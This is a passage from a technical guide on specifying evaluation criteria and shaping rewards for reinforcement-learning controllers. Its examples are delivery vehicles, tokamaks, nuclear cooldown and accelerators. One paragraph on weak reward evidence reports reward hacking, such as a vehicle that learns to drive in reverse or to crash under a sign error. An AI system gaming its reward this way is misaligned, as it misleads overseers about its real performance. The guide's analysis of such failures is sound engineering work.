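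| Operating conditions | Not stated in the requirement | Not stated in the requirement | Not stated in the requirement |
| Required probability | At least 0.6 | Not stated | At most 0.1, on the likeliest reading |
| Confidence | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The destination requirement is almost testable. A tester can run many missions and count arrivals within 250 steps, but first needs to know how close counts as arriving. The requirement mentions a destination area, while in the formal model the verification team later used, arrival requires a distance of exactly zero.

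A tester needs to know whether the 20-step limit on time in unsafe zones applies to consecutive steps or to the total. A vehicle that crosses three zones in 8 steps each spends 24 steps inside, but never more than 8 in a row. The hazard study shows that the limit should apply to the total. It also puts the danger at around 20 steps or more, so a vehicle that spends exactly 20 steps inside meets the requirement but may already have damaged its load. Because the requirement states no probability, it literally means that no mission may ever exceed the limit.

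The collision requirement is the most ambiguous. Read literally, it requires the vehicle to avoid the obstacle with a probability of 0.1, so the vehicle could crash on nine missions out of ten. The verification team's formula has "at most 0.1", so the requirement presumably means that the vehicle may collide on at most 10% of missions. At that rate, the chance of at least one collision in ten missions is 65%. But "on any mission" could also mean that the chance of a collision over all missions is at most 0.1. For a vehicle that makes 1,000 missions, this would require a collision rate of about 1 in 10,000 missions, which is roughly a thousand times stricter. A testable version would be "On missions with random placement, the probability that the vehicle touches the obstacle before the mission ends is at most 0.1 per mission, shown with 95% confidence."

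### Why the reward is weak evidence

The developers rewarded the vehicle for getting closer to its destination and penalized it 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. This reward doesn't encode the requirements' thresholds, which are the 20-step limit, the energy limit and the two probabilities. The controller's inputs are 48 range readings, which don't include the energy left or the time already spent in unsafe zones, so it can't treat the twenty-first step in a zone differently from the first.

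Imrie and colleagues advise teams to assume that the reward carries minimal information about behaviour. It can indicate whether the controller is learning and whether training has levelled off. If developers train several candidates on different rewards, the returns aren't comparable. A controller can also get a high return through reward hacking. They give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods.

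An apparent sign error in the paper strengthens the case. The printed formula subtracts a collision term of −10, which would add 10 to the reward. This is presumably a misprint, since the trained vehicle mostly avoids the obstacle. But if the code had the same error, the total reward would still rise during training as the vehicle learned to crash. Counting collisions would expose the error immediately.

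Reverse driving is a harder problem because it would pass all three criteria. Independent testers can only catch what somebody thought to measure, so a team has to be willing to add a criterion when it sees unforeseen behaviour. Imrie and colleagues allow for this by having the team return to an earlier stage and keep a log of its design choices, including the reward.

### What the verification team found

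The developers' test plan had 1,000 random missions. The verification team wrote a separate plan, which the developers could not see, with 500 random missions and 250 that began only 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The verifiers also ran 5,000 missions to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle's behaviour, and used a program called PRISM to compute how often the modelled vehicle reaches the destination or collides.

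| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random missions | Starts near the obstacle | Probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the developers' tests and the random missions, but missed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to revise the training and test plans. The separate plan was useful here because the developers had no reason to stop based on their own tests.

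The probabilistic model adds less than its column suggests, because it describes the same controller in the same simulator and would share any error in the simulation. Its formulas, written in a formal logic for probabilities, also swap the codes for collision and arrival. As printed, they require a collision on at least 60% of missions and an arrival on at most 10%. The reported results clearly follow the intended meaning.

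Several verdicts would have changed if the criteria had stated a confidence level. The 60.8% arrival rate comes from 304 of 500 missions, and its 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 65% doesn't show that the true rate is at least 60%. The 57.6% rate near the obstacle has an interval of about 51% to 64%, which doesn't establish a failure or a real difference from the random missions. The 19 collisions in 250 missions near the obstacle are consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%, so they don't show that the controller meets the collision requirement there. It does meet the requirement in the random missions, where the upper bound is about 7.5%.

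### How a small change of definition alters the verdict

The requirement limits each mission to 20 steps in the unsafe zone, but the team tested only the mean. With a mean of 15.51 over 500 missions, as many as 369 missions could have exceeded the limit, if each spent 21 steps there and the rest spent almost none. The true number is probably much lower, but it can't be determined from the mean. A mean of 23.48, however, proves that at least one mission exceeded the limit. The right statistic is the maximum, or the share of missions above 20 steps if the team is willing to tolerate a few.

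Crashes also distort the mean. A vehicle that hits the obstacle on its fifth step spends at most five steps in a zone, so a controller that crashes more often can score better on zone time. The count also stops when the energy runs out, although a vehicle stranded inside a zone would keep exposing its load.

Two controllers with the same failure rate per step can differ by a factor of a hundred in the share of runs that fail. Suppose the cooling vessel is above 90 °C on 1 step in 10,000, and a two-hour run has 1,440 steps. If the bad steps are scattered independently, about 13% of runs contain at least one. If they come in single excursions of 12 minutes, only 0.1% do.

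Whether a run passes also depends on the time window being evaluated. A vessel that peaks at 95 °C and then returns to 80 °C passes a test of its final temperature but fails a test of the whole run. In the vehicle example, training episodes could last 500 steps, twice as long as the energy supply, to give the vehicle more time to explore. An arrival at step 300 would then count as a success in the training log but fail the requirement.

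The operating conditions may have the largest effect. Senczyszyn (2025) tested a learned controller that had to keep a minimum separation from obstacles. It succeeded in 100% of baseline tests, 90% with a new type of obstacle and 55% in heavy wind. After the developers added wind to the training, success rose from 55% to 95%. So whether the first controller met a criterion such as "maintains separation in 95% of runs" would have depended on the weather in the test plan.

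Whether the delivery vehicle failed also depends on which conditions its requirement covers. If the required 60% arrival rate is an average over random placements, a rate of 57.6% from starts near the obstacle doesn't violate it. If it applies to each kind of start separately, 57.6% is too low. Imrie and colleagues chose the stricter reading, which is sensible for a safety requirement, but the requirement itself allows either.

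### Criteria that pull against each other

A vehicle that never moves will never hit the obstacle, and it will never enter an unsafe zone if it starts outside them, but it will also never deliver anything. For this reason, Imrie and colleagues had the team flag to the developers that the zone and collision requirements work against reaching the destination. A detour around a zone protects the goods but uses energy. In the random missions, about a third of the vehicles neither arrived nor collided, so they presumably ran out of energy.

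Before training starts, someone should check that the criteria can all be met together. Some random layouts may have no route that meets them all. A conventional route planner with full knowledge of the map could estimate how many. If the planner can complete the delivery without breaking a limit on only 70% of layouts, a requirement of 80% cannot be met whatever the reward.

The team also has to decide whether the criteria must all hold in the same run. The published averages are consistent with all 304 successful vehicles having spent 21 steps in the zones, one over the limit. That is very unlikely, but if it happened, the vehicle met the arrival target without ever delivering its goods safely. A joint criterion would count only missions in which the vehicle arrives, stays off the obstacle and spends at most 20 steps in the zones. If the criteria can't all be met, the people responsible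 for the system should decide which one gives way, because otherwise whoever sets the reward weights will decide it.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Official rules for controllers trained by reinforcement learning are still being drafted. In June 2026, EASA, the European Union's regulator for aviation safety, published a draft third issue of its AI concept paper (EASA, 2026), which extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still listed the paper as a proposed issue in early December.

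Formal rulemaking is further behind on this subject. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and that reinforcement learning will come later. EASA had not yet responded to comments when Ryan (2026) described its progress in September in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA also intends to limit how critical an AI system may be at first, and to bar safety-related systems from learning continuously. A controller that retrains every night, like the one for hotel cooling, would presumably not qualify.

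For a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September, EASA (2026) suggested questions for authorities to ask applicants. They include what the boundaries of the intended operating domain are, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the applicant will detect worsening performance in service. A team with complete criteria could easily answer the first two. The questions on development are less applicable because they concern how people selected and labelled datasets, and none concerns the reward.

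Aviation's technical standard for machine learning, ED-324, is also a draft. The responsible EUROCAE working group's page, *WG-114*, lists target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. In August 2025, Jahn (2025) described the standard's first issue as limited to supervised learning that doesn't adapt in service. It also stops at design assurance level C, which leaves out the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

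*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes sorting applications into four levels by their worst foreseeable consequence and the controller's authority. Applicants at the top level would have to meet the requirements of all four. They would have to define worst-case scenarios and show both that the controller issues no forbidden command and that no sequence of permitted commands leads to an unsafe state. Because retraining can change a network's behaviour throughout, Ribeiro and colleagues would certify a retrained controller as a new one in safety-critical uses.

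Imrie and colleagues say that conventional functional safety standards for road vehicles have failed to address the particular features of machine learning. The main document meant to fill this gap, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety arguments for AI in production vehicles but not the details of specific methods. ISO's table of contents shows that the chapter on deriving safety requirements has a section for supervised learning, including the design of metrics and thresholds, but none for reinforcement learning. ISO has already marked the document for revision.

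## Choosing the shape and scale of one reward term

The simplest reward has one term, a function that turns a single error into a number. For the cooling vessel, the error $e$ is the distance from 80 °C. The designer chooses the function's shape, its width (the range of errors over which the reward falls from high to low) and its magnitude. Shape and width affect how the reward ranks imperfect controllers, so a poor choice can cause a ranking mismatch. Magnitude doesn't affect the ranking, but it can affect whether training finds a good controller.

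### Common shapes

A training algorithm learns from differences in reward, so it helps to know how much each shape raises the reward when the error shrinks. The table gives this increase for the vessel, with a width $s$ of 2 °C, when the error falls from 0.2 °C to zero and when it falls from 10 to 9 °C.

| Shape | Reward | Gain from 0.2 to 0 °C | Gain from 10 to 9 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear with a floor | $\max(0,\ 1 - e/s)$ | 0.10 | 0 |
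| Absolute error | $-e/s$ | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic | $-(e/s)^2$ | 0.01 | 4.75 |
| Step | 1 if $e \le s$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | $\exp(-e/s)$ | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Gaussian (bell-shaped) | $\exp(-(e/s)^2)$ | 0.01 | 0.000000002 |
| Lorentzian | $1/(1 + (e/s)^2)$ | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Tokamak sigmoid | $2/(1 + 19^{\,e/s})$ | 0.15 | 0.000003 |

At an error of 10 °C, the Gaussian, the sigmoid, the step and the linear reward with a floor are all nearly flat, so they give the algorithm no direction. The Lorentzian looks like the Gaussian near the target but falls much more slowly, so it still gives a usable signal at five times its width. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) uses a related form, with 1 added to the denominator to keep the reward between 0 and 1, and cites earlier findings that bounded rewards can make training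 more stable.

Engineers often start with squared error because classical optimal control uses it to get exact solutions for linear systems. Reinforcement learning doesn't require squared error, which penalizes small errors very little. Engel and Babuška (2014), in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, trained controllers to swing a one-jointed robot arm from hanging down to horizontal and hold it there. They ran 50 training experiments for each of three rewards, which penalized the angle error and the speed. With squared error, the arm moved quickly but stopped short, with an average final error of 0.142 radians, or about 8°. With absolute error, the average fell to 0.045 radians, or about 3°.

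In a typical run, the first ten or so of 100 steps accounted for more than 90% of the total penalty under squared error, compared with about 60% under absolute error. Engel and Babuška also found that a controller with a large permanent error earned more discounted return than one with almost none, because it slowed down sooner and the reward also penalized speed. Making the reward even steeper near the target, by using the square root of the error, didn't help. Training became unstable and the average final error was 0.249 radians, but the researchers could not explain why.

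The exponential is also steepest at zero error. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses exponentials for an aircraft's position, attitude and rotation rates, with the aim of keeping errors within bounds without punishing small deviations. A Gaussian, or any other function with a flat top, would fit that aim better.

A step reward matches a pass-or-fail criterion most closely, but the controller may never encounter it during training. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), a cart has to bring a pole upright. When every step outside the goal carried the same penalty, one training run never reached the goal in 300 episodes and so never learned a useful controller.

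### Wide and narrow rewards

Fusion researchers often use a sigmoid with two reference errors, called "good" and "bad":

$$r(e) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1 + 19^{\,(e - \text{good})/(\text{bad} - \text{good})}}\right)$$

The reward is 1 for any error up to "good" and falls to 0.1 at "bad". Tracey and colleagues print the formula with the two reference errors swapped, so code copied from it would give full reward to errors of "bad" or more. Their description makes the intended formula clear, and Subbotin and colleagues print it correctly.

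The next table compares two settings that Tracey and colleagues tested for the shape of a plasma.

| Error | Wide: good 0.5 cm, bad 5 cm | Narrow: good 0 cm, bad 2.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 cm | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |

Reducing the error from 1 cm to 0.3 cm adds 0.16 to the wide reward and 0.35 to the narrow one, so the narrow reward gives more incentive for precision. Reducing it from 6 cm to 5 cm adds 0.047 to the wide reward but only 0.004 to the narrow one, so a controller that starts far from the target gets almost no guidance from the narrow reward.

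A narrow reward can score a controller with occasional large errors above one with constant small errors. Suppose one controller is always off by 1 cm, and another is exact on 80% of steps and off by 5 cm on the rest. The wide reward scores the steady controller slightly higher, at 0.84 against 0.82, but the narrow reward scores the erratic one much higher, at 0.80 against 0.47. An error of 2.5 cm already loses 90% of the narrow reward, so an error of 5 cm loses little more. If the plasma touches the wall at 4 cm, the narrow reward gives the higher score to the controller that lets this happen.

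### Testing the width on a tokamak

Tracey and colleagues tested these settings in 2023 for TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, and later fusion controllers use the same function. The simplest task in the 2023 tests was to hold a plasma in the shape it already had. The researchers trained five controllers in simulation for each reward, and the table shows the averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| Reward | Shape error (cm) | Plasma current error (%) |
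|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.567 ± 0.221 | 0.353 ± 0.221 |
| Narrow | 0.201 ± 0.057 | 0.238 ± 0.076 |
| Gradually narrowed | 0.490 ± 0.196 | 0.450 ± 0.321 |

The narrow reward cut the shape error by 65%, and a large gap separates its interval from the wide reward's. The narrow reward worked here because each episode began close to the target, where even a narrow reward has a useful slope.

For the third reward, they set "good" to 0 and lowered "bad" from 10 cm to 2.5 cm over roughly the first 60% of training. This did not clearly improve on the wide reward. The controller's training is guided by a *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward. Their explanation is that the critic received different rewards for the same states while the reward kept changing, so its estimates lagged behind. The algorithm also kept data with out-of-date rewards for a while and explored less as training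 went on, so the controller may have had less chance to adapt to the final reward.

In their harder task, the "snowflake", the controller creates two X-points, places where the plasma's edge would cross itself, and then brings them together. This time they changed the width of the reward for the X-points' position. They again trained five controllers for each method.

| Training | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) | Plasma current error (%) |
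|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.669 ± 0.491 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.848 ± 1.710 |
| Wide, then more training with the same reward | 0.541 ± 0.112 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.502 ± 0.423 |
| Wide, then narrow | 0.289 ± 0.027 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.717 ± 0.624 |
| Narrow from the start | 1.199 ± 1.102 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 6.143 ± 4.602 |

Training on the narrow reward from the start usually failed. The controllers typically couldn't bring in the second X-point at the right place, and a badly placed X-point earned almost no reward and gave little indication of how to improve. A smooth minimum, which gives most weight to the worst term, added to the problem by hiding progress on the other terms. The wide intervals suggest that some runs did much better than others.

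Training on the wide reward first and then the narrow one reduced the X-point error by 57% compared with the wide reward alone. Part of that gain came from the extra training. Compared with controllers given the same extra training on the wide reward, the reduction was 47%, with intervals that don't overlap. The other two errors were slightly higher than in those controllers, but the differences were not statistically significant.

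The gradual schedule and the two-stage method both changed the reward during training, but the two-stage method changed it only once, after the controller had learned the task. That may be why it worked better, although the two methods were tried on different tasks.

In the simple task, the narrow reward reduced the simulated shape error to 0.178 cm, from 0.350 cm for a controller trained on the same updated software. On TCV, the real tokamak, the narrow-reward controller had the larger error, 0.863 cm against 0.698 cm. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the narrow-reward controller may have performed worse under those conditions. The difference could also be chance, since each controller was tested in only one discharge. The researchers conclude that reducing the simulated error further would have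 brought little benefit until the simulator matched the machine better.

In the snowflake task on TCV, the new controller's X-point error was 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm for an earlier controller. But growing vertical oscillations ended the discharge 0.58 seconds after the new controller took over, and the error figure covers only the time before that. The test was a success if judged by X-point accuracy, but a failure if the plasma had to survive. One discharge is not enough to tell whether the narrower reward contributed to the loss of control.

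### Four rewards for an emergency cooldown

In *Evaluation of Noise Robustness of DRL-Based Autonomous Aggressive Cooldown Control*, Seoung, Bae and Lee (2025) compared reward shapes for an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant. If a small pipe break drains coolant and the safety injection system fails, operators have to cool the reactor quickly so that low-pressure pumps can take over. They do this by releasing steam through valves and feeding water to the steam generators. The cooling rate is limited to 55.6 °C per hour because faster cooling can put damaging thermal stress on the reactor vessel and pipes.

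The researchers also used 55.6 °C per hour as the target. With $d$ as the distance from the target in °C per hour, they trained simulated controllers on four rewards:

1. A linear reward of $1000(1 - d/5)$ on both sides of the target, and 0 when $d$ is 5 or more.
2. The same linear reward below the target, and 0 above it.
3. A steeper reward of $1000(1 - d/5)^3$ below the target, and 0 above it.
4. A step reward of 1000 when $d$ is less than 0.05, and 0 otherwise.

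All four rewards are narrow compared with the distance a controller has to cover. If the plant starts with a cooling rate near zero, the first three rewards stay at 0 until the rate exceeds about 50 °C per hour. Seoung and colleagues dealt with sparse rewards by using hindsight experience replay, which recalculates a failed episode's rewards as though the result it reached had been the target.

The researchers tested each trained controller in ten runs. The "overshoot ratio" measures how often the cooling rate went over the limit. The last column shows the squared error when they added noise to the feedwater flow signal.

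| Reward | Overshoot ratio (%) | Mean squared error | Mean squared error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, both sides | 61.5 | 9.5 | 9.7 |
| Linear, zero above the limit | 10.9 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Cubic, zero above the limit | 17.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Step | 19.2 | 10.2 | 10.4 |

The best reward depends on the criterion. The one-sided linear reward gave the fewest overshoots, while the cubic reward gave the most accurate tracking. All four controllers fail if the rate must never go over the limit. Seoung and colleagues call the cubic reward the most balanced, which is reasonable for tracking accuracy, but its controller went over the limit more often than the one-sided linear controller.

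A simple calculation helps explain this trade-off. Suppose the cooling rate is normally distributed around an average that the controller chooses, with a standard deviation of 1 °C per hour. Under the two-sided linear reward, the best average is exactly at the limit, so the rate is too high half the time. Under the one-sided linear reward, the best average is about 1.3 °C per hour below the limit, and the rate is too high about 10% of the time. The cubic reward falls faster as the controller backs away from the limit, so the best average is only 0.8 °C per hour below it, and the rate is too high about 21% of the time. A steeper one-sided reward therefore brings the controller closer to the limit but also over it more often, as in the study.

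The calculation doesn't explain the results for the step reward. It predicts overshoot nearly half the time, but the study found overshoot 19% of the time, along with the worst accuracy. Perhaps the controller rarely reached the tiny rewarded band and learned little from it.

Like the vessel's linear reward, a flat zero beyond the limit does nothing to reduce the size of an overshoot. The study doesn't report overshoot sizes, which matter for thermal stress.

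The most obvious improvement is to set the target below the limit. The squared error under the cubic reward corresponds to a typical error of about 2.1 °C per hour. If the errors were normally distributed around the target, moving the target 5 °C per hour below the limit would bring the overshoot ratio below 1% and lengthen the cooldown by about 10%. A hard limit would still need separate protection, such as a safety filter.

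Seoung and colleagues report ten tests of each trained model but don't mention repeating the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting values and its random exploration. Repeated tests of one controller can't show how much the results would change if training were repeated with the same reward. The drop from 61.5% to 10.9% is large and has a clear explanation, but the difference between 17.5% and 19.2% could easily come from chance in training. So could the effect of noise, which raised the squared error by 1.4% to 2.3%.

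### Setting the width from the required tolerance

The designer can start by choosing how much reward to give at the edge of the tolerance. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026), in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, did this for an aircraft that has to stay near a point on the ground. They used a Gaussian reward and based its width on the distance that satisfies the tracking requirement, so flying closer earns little extra. They set the initial reward at a nominal distance to $1 - 1/\mathrm{e}$, or about 0.63.

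For a Gaussian, this rule gives a width of about 1.5 times the tolerance and puts the steepest part of the curve almost exactly at the tolerance. For the sigmoid with "good" at 0, the same rule puts "bad" at about 3.8 times the tolerance. The vessel has to stay within 1 °C for 95% of the run, so "bad" would start at an error of about 3.8 °C.

The width also has to suit what the machine can do. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so Enriquez Fernandez and Bird set their nominal distance to the radius of a turn at half the maximum bank angle. At their test speed of 16 metres per second, that radius is about 97 metres, and the tightest possible circle has a radius of 45 metres. A reward 10 metres wide would be close to zero all the way round even the tightest circle. Similarly, if the vessel's thermometer has an error of 0.3 °C, a reward that distinguishes 0.1 °C from 0.2 °C mostly encourages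 the controller to react to noise. Setting "good" to 0.3 °C would remove that incentive. The simulator's accuracy matters too, as the TCV tests showed.

Next, the designer should check the reward at the largest error expected in training. *Reinforcement-learning-assisted control of four-roll mills*, a 2025 study of moving a droplet with rotating cylinders, used settings that made the reward vary over the whole distance the droplet might travel. *Stabilising viscous extensional flows using Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studied a similar task, varied how sharply peaked the reward was. A setting of 0.01 made the reward too flat to distinguish good actions from bad, and a setting of 10 made all bad actions look equally bad. Results were similar between 0.5 and 1.5, so a designer may not need to find an exact value.

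For the vessel, suppose training includes errors of up to 8 °C. With "bad" at 3.8 °C, reducing the error from 8 to 7 °C adds 0.005 to the reward, while reducing it from 1 °C to zero adds 0.37. If training stalls, the designer can start with a wider reward and narrow it once the controller works, as Tracey and colleagues did. The designer can also add a wide function to the narrow one and keep both throughout training. With a mix of 70% of this sigmoid and 30% of a Lorentzian with a width of 8 °C, reducing the error from 8 to 7 °C adds 0.023.

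*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a mixture for a robot arm that must follow a target to within 2 cm. The main term is a sum of three Gaussians with widths of 2, 5 and 15 cm and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At 10 cm from the target, the sum is still 0.12, while the 2 cm Gaussian alone would give less than 0.00001. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) also combines two widths, one to speed up the early response and the other to reduce the final error.

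Subbotin and colleagues used a single, fairly wide reward for DIII-D, with "good" at 0 and "bad" at 8 cm. They ended training episodes at 16 cm, where the sigmoid falls to 0.006. Their controller took over when the plasma was already near its target shape. The reward is still 0.78 at an error of 1.2 cm, but one of their controllers mostly kept the error below 1.2 cm on the real machine. A controller trained with a wide reward can evidently achieve errors much smaller than the reward's width. They didn't test a narrower reward, which might have done better or worse.

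Different variables may need different shapes as well as different widths. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, controlled the current and position of the plasma in a Chinese tokamak. Plasma current changes slowly and can be far off early in training or after a handover, so they used a gently falling sigmoid that reaches 0.1 at an error of 15%. For position, they used an S-shaped curve that stays high for small errors and then drops quickly:

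$$q(e) = \frac{1}{1 + 19^{\,2e/b - 1}}$$

The reward is 0.95 at zero error, 0.5 at an error of half $b$, and 0.05 at an error of $b$. Guo and colleagues set $b$ to 15% of the target for the radial position and to 5 cm for the vertical position, where errors are more dangerous. These widths only determine where the reward changes most, and Guo and colleagues stress that the widths aren't accuracy requirements.

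In a comparison of one discharge per controller, the learned controller's average radial error was 0.5 cm, against 1.6 cm for the PID controller. The average current error was almost the same, at 5.9 and 5.8 kiloamperes, but the largest was 32 kiloamperes for the learned controller and 19 for PID. A criterion based on average radial error would favour the learned controller, while one based on the largest current error would favour PID. The experiment did not really test the vertical width, because a separate PID loop handled vertical control.

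### When a step reward works

Wulff and Lasheen (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams*, trained controllers at CERN to split each bunch of protons in the Proton Synchrotron into three equal bunches by adjusting the phases and voltage of the accelerating fields. They measured error as the difference between the resulting bunches. They found that controllers reached the best settings faster with a simple step reward than with comparable continuous rewards, though they give no figures for the comparison.

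Wulff and Lasheen use a stepped reward. Each adjustment incurs a penalty that is fixed within each error band and smaller in lower bands. Reaching the lowest band earns a reward of 100 and ends the episode. They set that band's threshold to match their target beam quality and tuned the other thresholds by trial and error. In 50 simulated tests, the phase controller reached its target every time, taking 3.6 adjustments on average, and the voltage controller took 1.6.

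This success is consistent with the step reward's poor result in the cooldown study. The CERN reward has multiple bands that guide the controller toward the target, while the cooldown reward had a single band 0.05 °C per hour from the target. The CERN task also ends once the error is small enough, so the reward doesn't need to encourage further precision. A reactor controller has to keep the cooling rate below its limit throughout, and a step reward gives it no warning as it approaches the edge.

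A designer who uses a reward threshold to decide when a task is complete should check what errors that threshold allows. In *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning*, Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025) tuned a proton accelerator in Switzerland using eight measurements of the beam's phase. Their reward used the hyperbolic tangent, which saturates for large errors, and they counted tuning as successful when the reward was above −0.08. They describe this threshold as corresponding to phase errors of about 1° with modest use of the correction coils. But in their formula, an error of 1° on all eight measurements would give −0.20 even with no beam loss, so most of the errors have to be smaller than 1° to pass, especially on the outer probes, which have the largest weights. The threshold is therefore stricter than its description suggests, which is safer than being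 more lenient. They also found that reward design and the machine's operating constraints affected training far more than moderate changes to the algorithm's settings.

Any width chosen this way is only a starting point. The designer should train with at least one wider and one narrower reward, using several random seeds for each, and compare the controllers on the evaluation criteria, not on their returns.

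### Multiplying the whole reward by a constant

Unlike changing the width, multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which controller has the highest expected return. If a designer multiplies every reward by 1,000, the wide reward's scores of 0.84 and 0.82 in the earlier example become 840 and 820, and the steady controller still comes first. This holds only if the designer multiplies every term, including any penalty for ending an episode early, because multiplying one term alone changes its weight relative to the others.

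Magnitude can still change what training produces. Subbotin and colleagues, Seoung and colleagues, and Wulff and Lasheen all used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds a bonus for randomness to encourage exploration. At each step it maximises

$$r + \alpha H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how random the controller's choice is, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Multiplying $r$ by 1,000 while keeping $\alpha$ fixed has the same effect as dividing $\alpha$ by 1,000.

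Suppose the controller must choose between two valve commands, and the better one is worth 0.1 more in long-run reward. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value used for DIII-D and at CERN, the algorithm's ideal policy picks the better command about 62% of the time. Dividing the rewards by 10 lowers this to 51%, which is almost random. If the rewards are instead multiplied by 1,000, the controller picks the command it estimates to be better virtually every time. Its estimates are poor early in training, so it may then settle on the wrong command and stop exploring.

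Many versions of the algorithm adjust $\alpha$ automatically to keep the randomness near a chosen level, which removes much of this effect. Wulff and Lasheen found that training was faster with a fixed value in their case, so the magnitude of the reward still affected training.

Large rewards can also make the critic harder to train. With the discount factor of 0.9 used for DIII-D, the discounted sum of future rewards can't exceed 10 if each reward is at most 1, but it can reach 10,000 if rewards go up to 1,000. A new critic usually starts with outputs near zero, so its outputs must change much more to match the larger sums, and its errors produce much larger updates unless the algorithm rescales them.

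Seoung and colleagues used rewards of up to 1,000 and don't report their value of $\alpha$. All four of their rewards had the same maximum, so magnitude alone is unlikely to explain the large differences in their results, but it might have affected all four controllers. None of these studies varied the magnitude on its own, so the reason to think it matters comes from how the algorithms work. A designer can test this by multiplying the whole reward by 0.1 and by 10, keeping every other setting fixed, and training several controllers at each magnitude. If scores on the evaluation criteria differ between magnitudes by more than they vary between random seeds, the magnitude needs tuning along with the algorithm's other settings.

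## Combining several objectives into one reward

Most controllers have several objectives. The cooling vessel should stay at 80 °C, but its operator also wants to reduce valve wear and save water. A training algorithm needs a single number at each step, so the designer must choose a rule for combining the reward terms. That rule determines how much of one objective the controller may give up to gain on another.

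### Weights as exchange rates

The usual rule is the weighted sum,

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is a term and $w_i$ its weight. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. Suppose the vessel's reward is $-e^2 - 0.1v$, where $e$ is the temperature error in °C and $v$ is the valve's travel in percentage points per step. An error of 1 °C then costs as much as 10 points of travel. Because the error is squared, the rate changes along the way, and going from 3 to 4 °C costs as much as 70 points. A designer can work out a few such trades before training and ask the operator whether they are acceptable. If one term is a penalty for accidents, the same arithmetic gives the accident rate that the reward would tolerate.

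Weights reflect the relative importance of the terms only if the terms share a scale. If a programmer records the valve's position as a fraction from 0 to 1 instead of a percentage, $v$ shrinks a hundredfold, and the same weight of 0.1 barely penalizes valve travel. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) states as a formal result that weighted-sum methods are not scale invariant.

*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated industrial benchmark with three goals: low error, low consumption and low fatigue. The raw error cost was about 4,900 and the consumption cost about 400, and simply adding them failed. The designers divided the error by 10 before squaring it and gave consumption and fatigue weights of 0.005. The division makes the cost curve 100 times flatter, although they describe it as making the curve steep. If 4,900 is a squared error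 of 70, it becomes 49, while 400 becomes 2. With a weight of 1 on error, the error term would then be about 25 times as large as the consumption term, up from 12 times. The rescaling therefore made accuracy the main goal and left the other two as tie-breakers, as the designers intended.

Reward weights chosen for one system may not suit another. In *Building2Building*, Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) created 6,000 simulated buildings for training heating and cooling controllers. Energy use depends on the building and its equipment, so the same raw weights would trade off temperature against energy differently in each one. They divide the temperature and energy terms by constants that depend on the building type and a baseline controller's performance, so that a weight of 0.5 on energy means roughly the same thing in a house and in an office.

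Their temperature term also contains a trade-off that isn't visible in the weights, because it averages the squared error over all the zones of a building. In an office with 15 zones, the penalty is about the same when one zone is 4 °C too cold as when every zone is 1 °C off. If the criterion is that no zone may be more than 2 °C off, only the first case fails.

Alternatively, designers can state preferences in a form that doesn't depend on the scale of each reward. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020), the designer limits how much each objective can influence each policy update, so multiplying one reward by 1,000 doesn't increase its influence. Even when rewards are well scaled, changing their weights may not have the intended effect if one objective is much easier than another, as *GDPO* (2026) reports for language models. In that study, giving the easier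 reward only when the model also met the harder goal worked better.

### Giving most weight to the worst term

With a weighted sum, a controller can make up for a poor term with good ones. Several fusion controllers use a smooth minimum instead, which gives most weight to whichever term is currently worst. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, used this form for a simulated ramp-up of the EAST tokamak:

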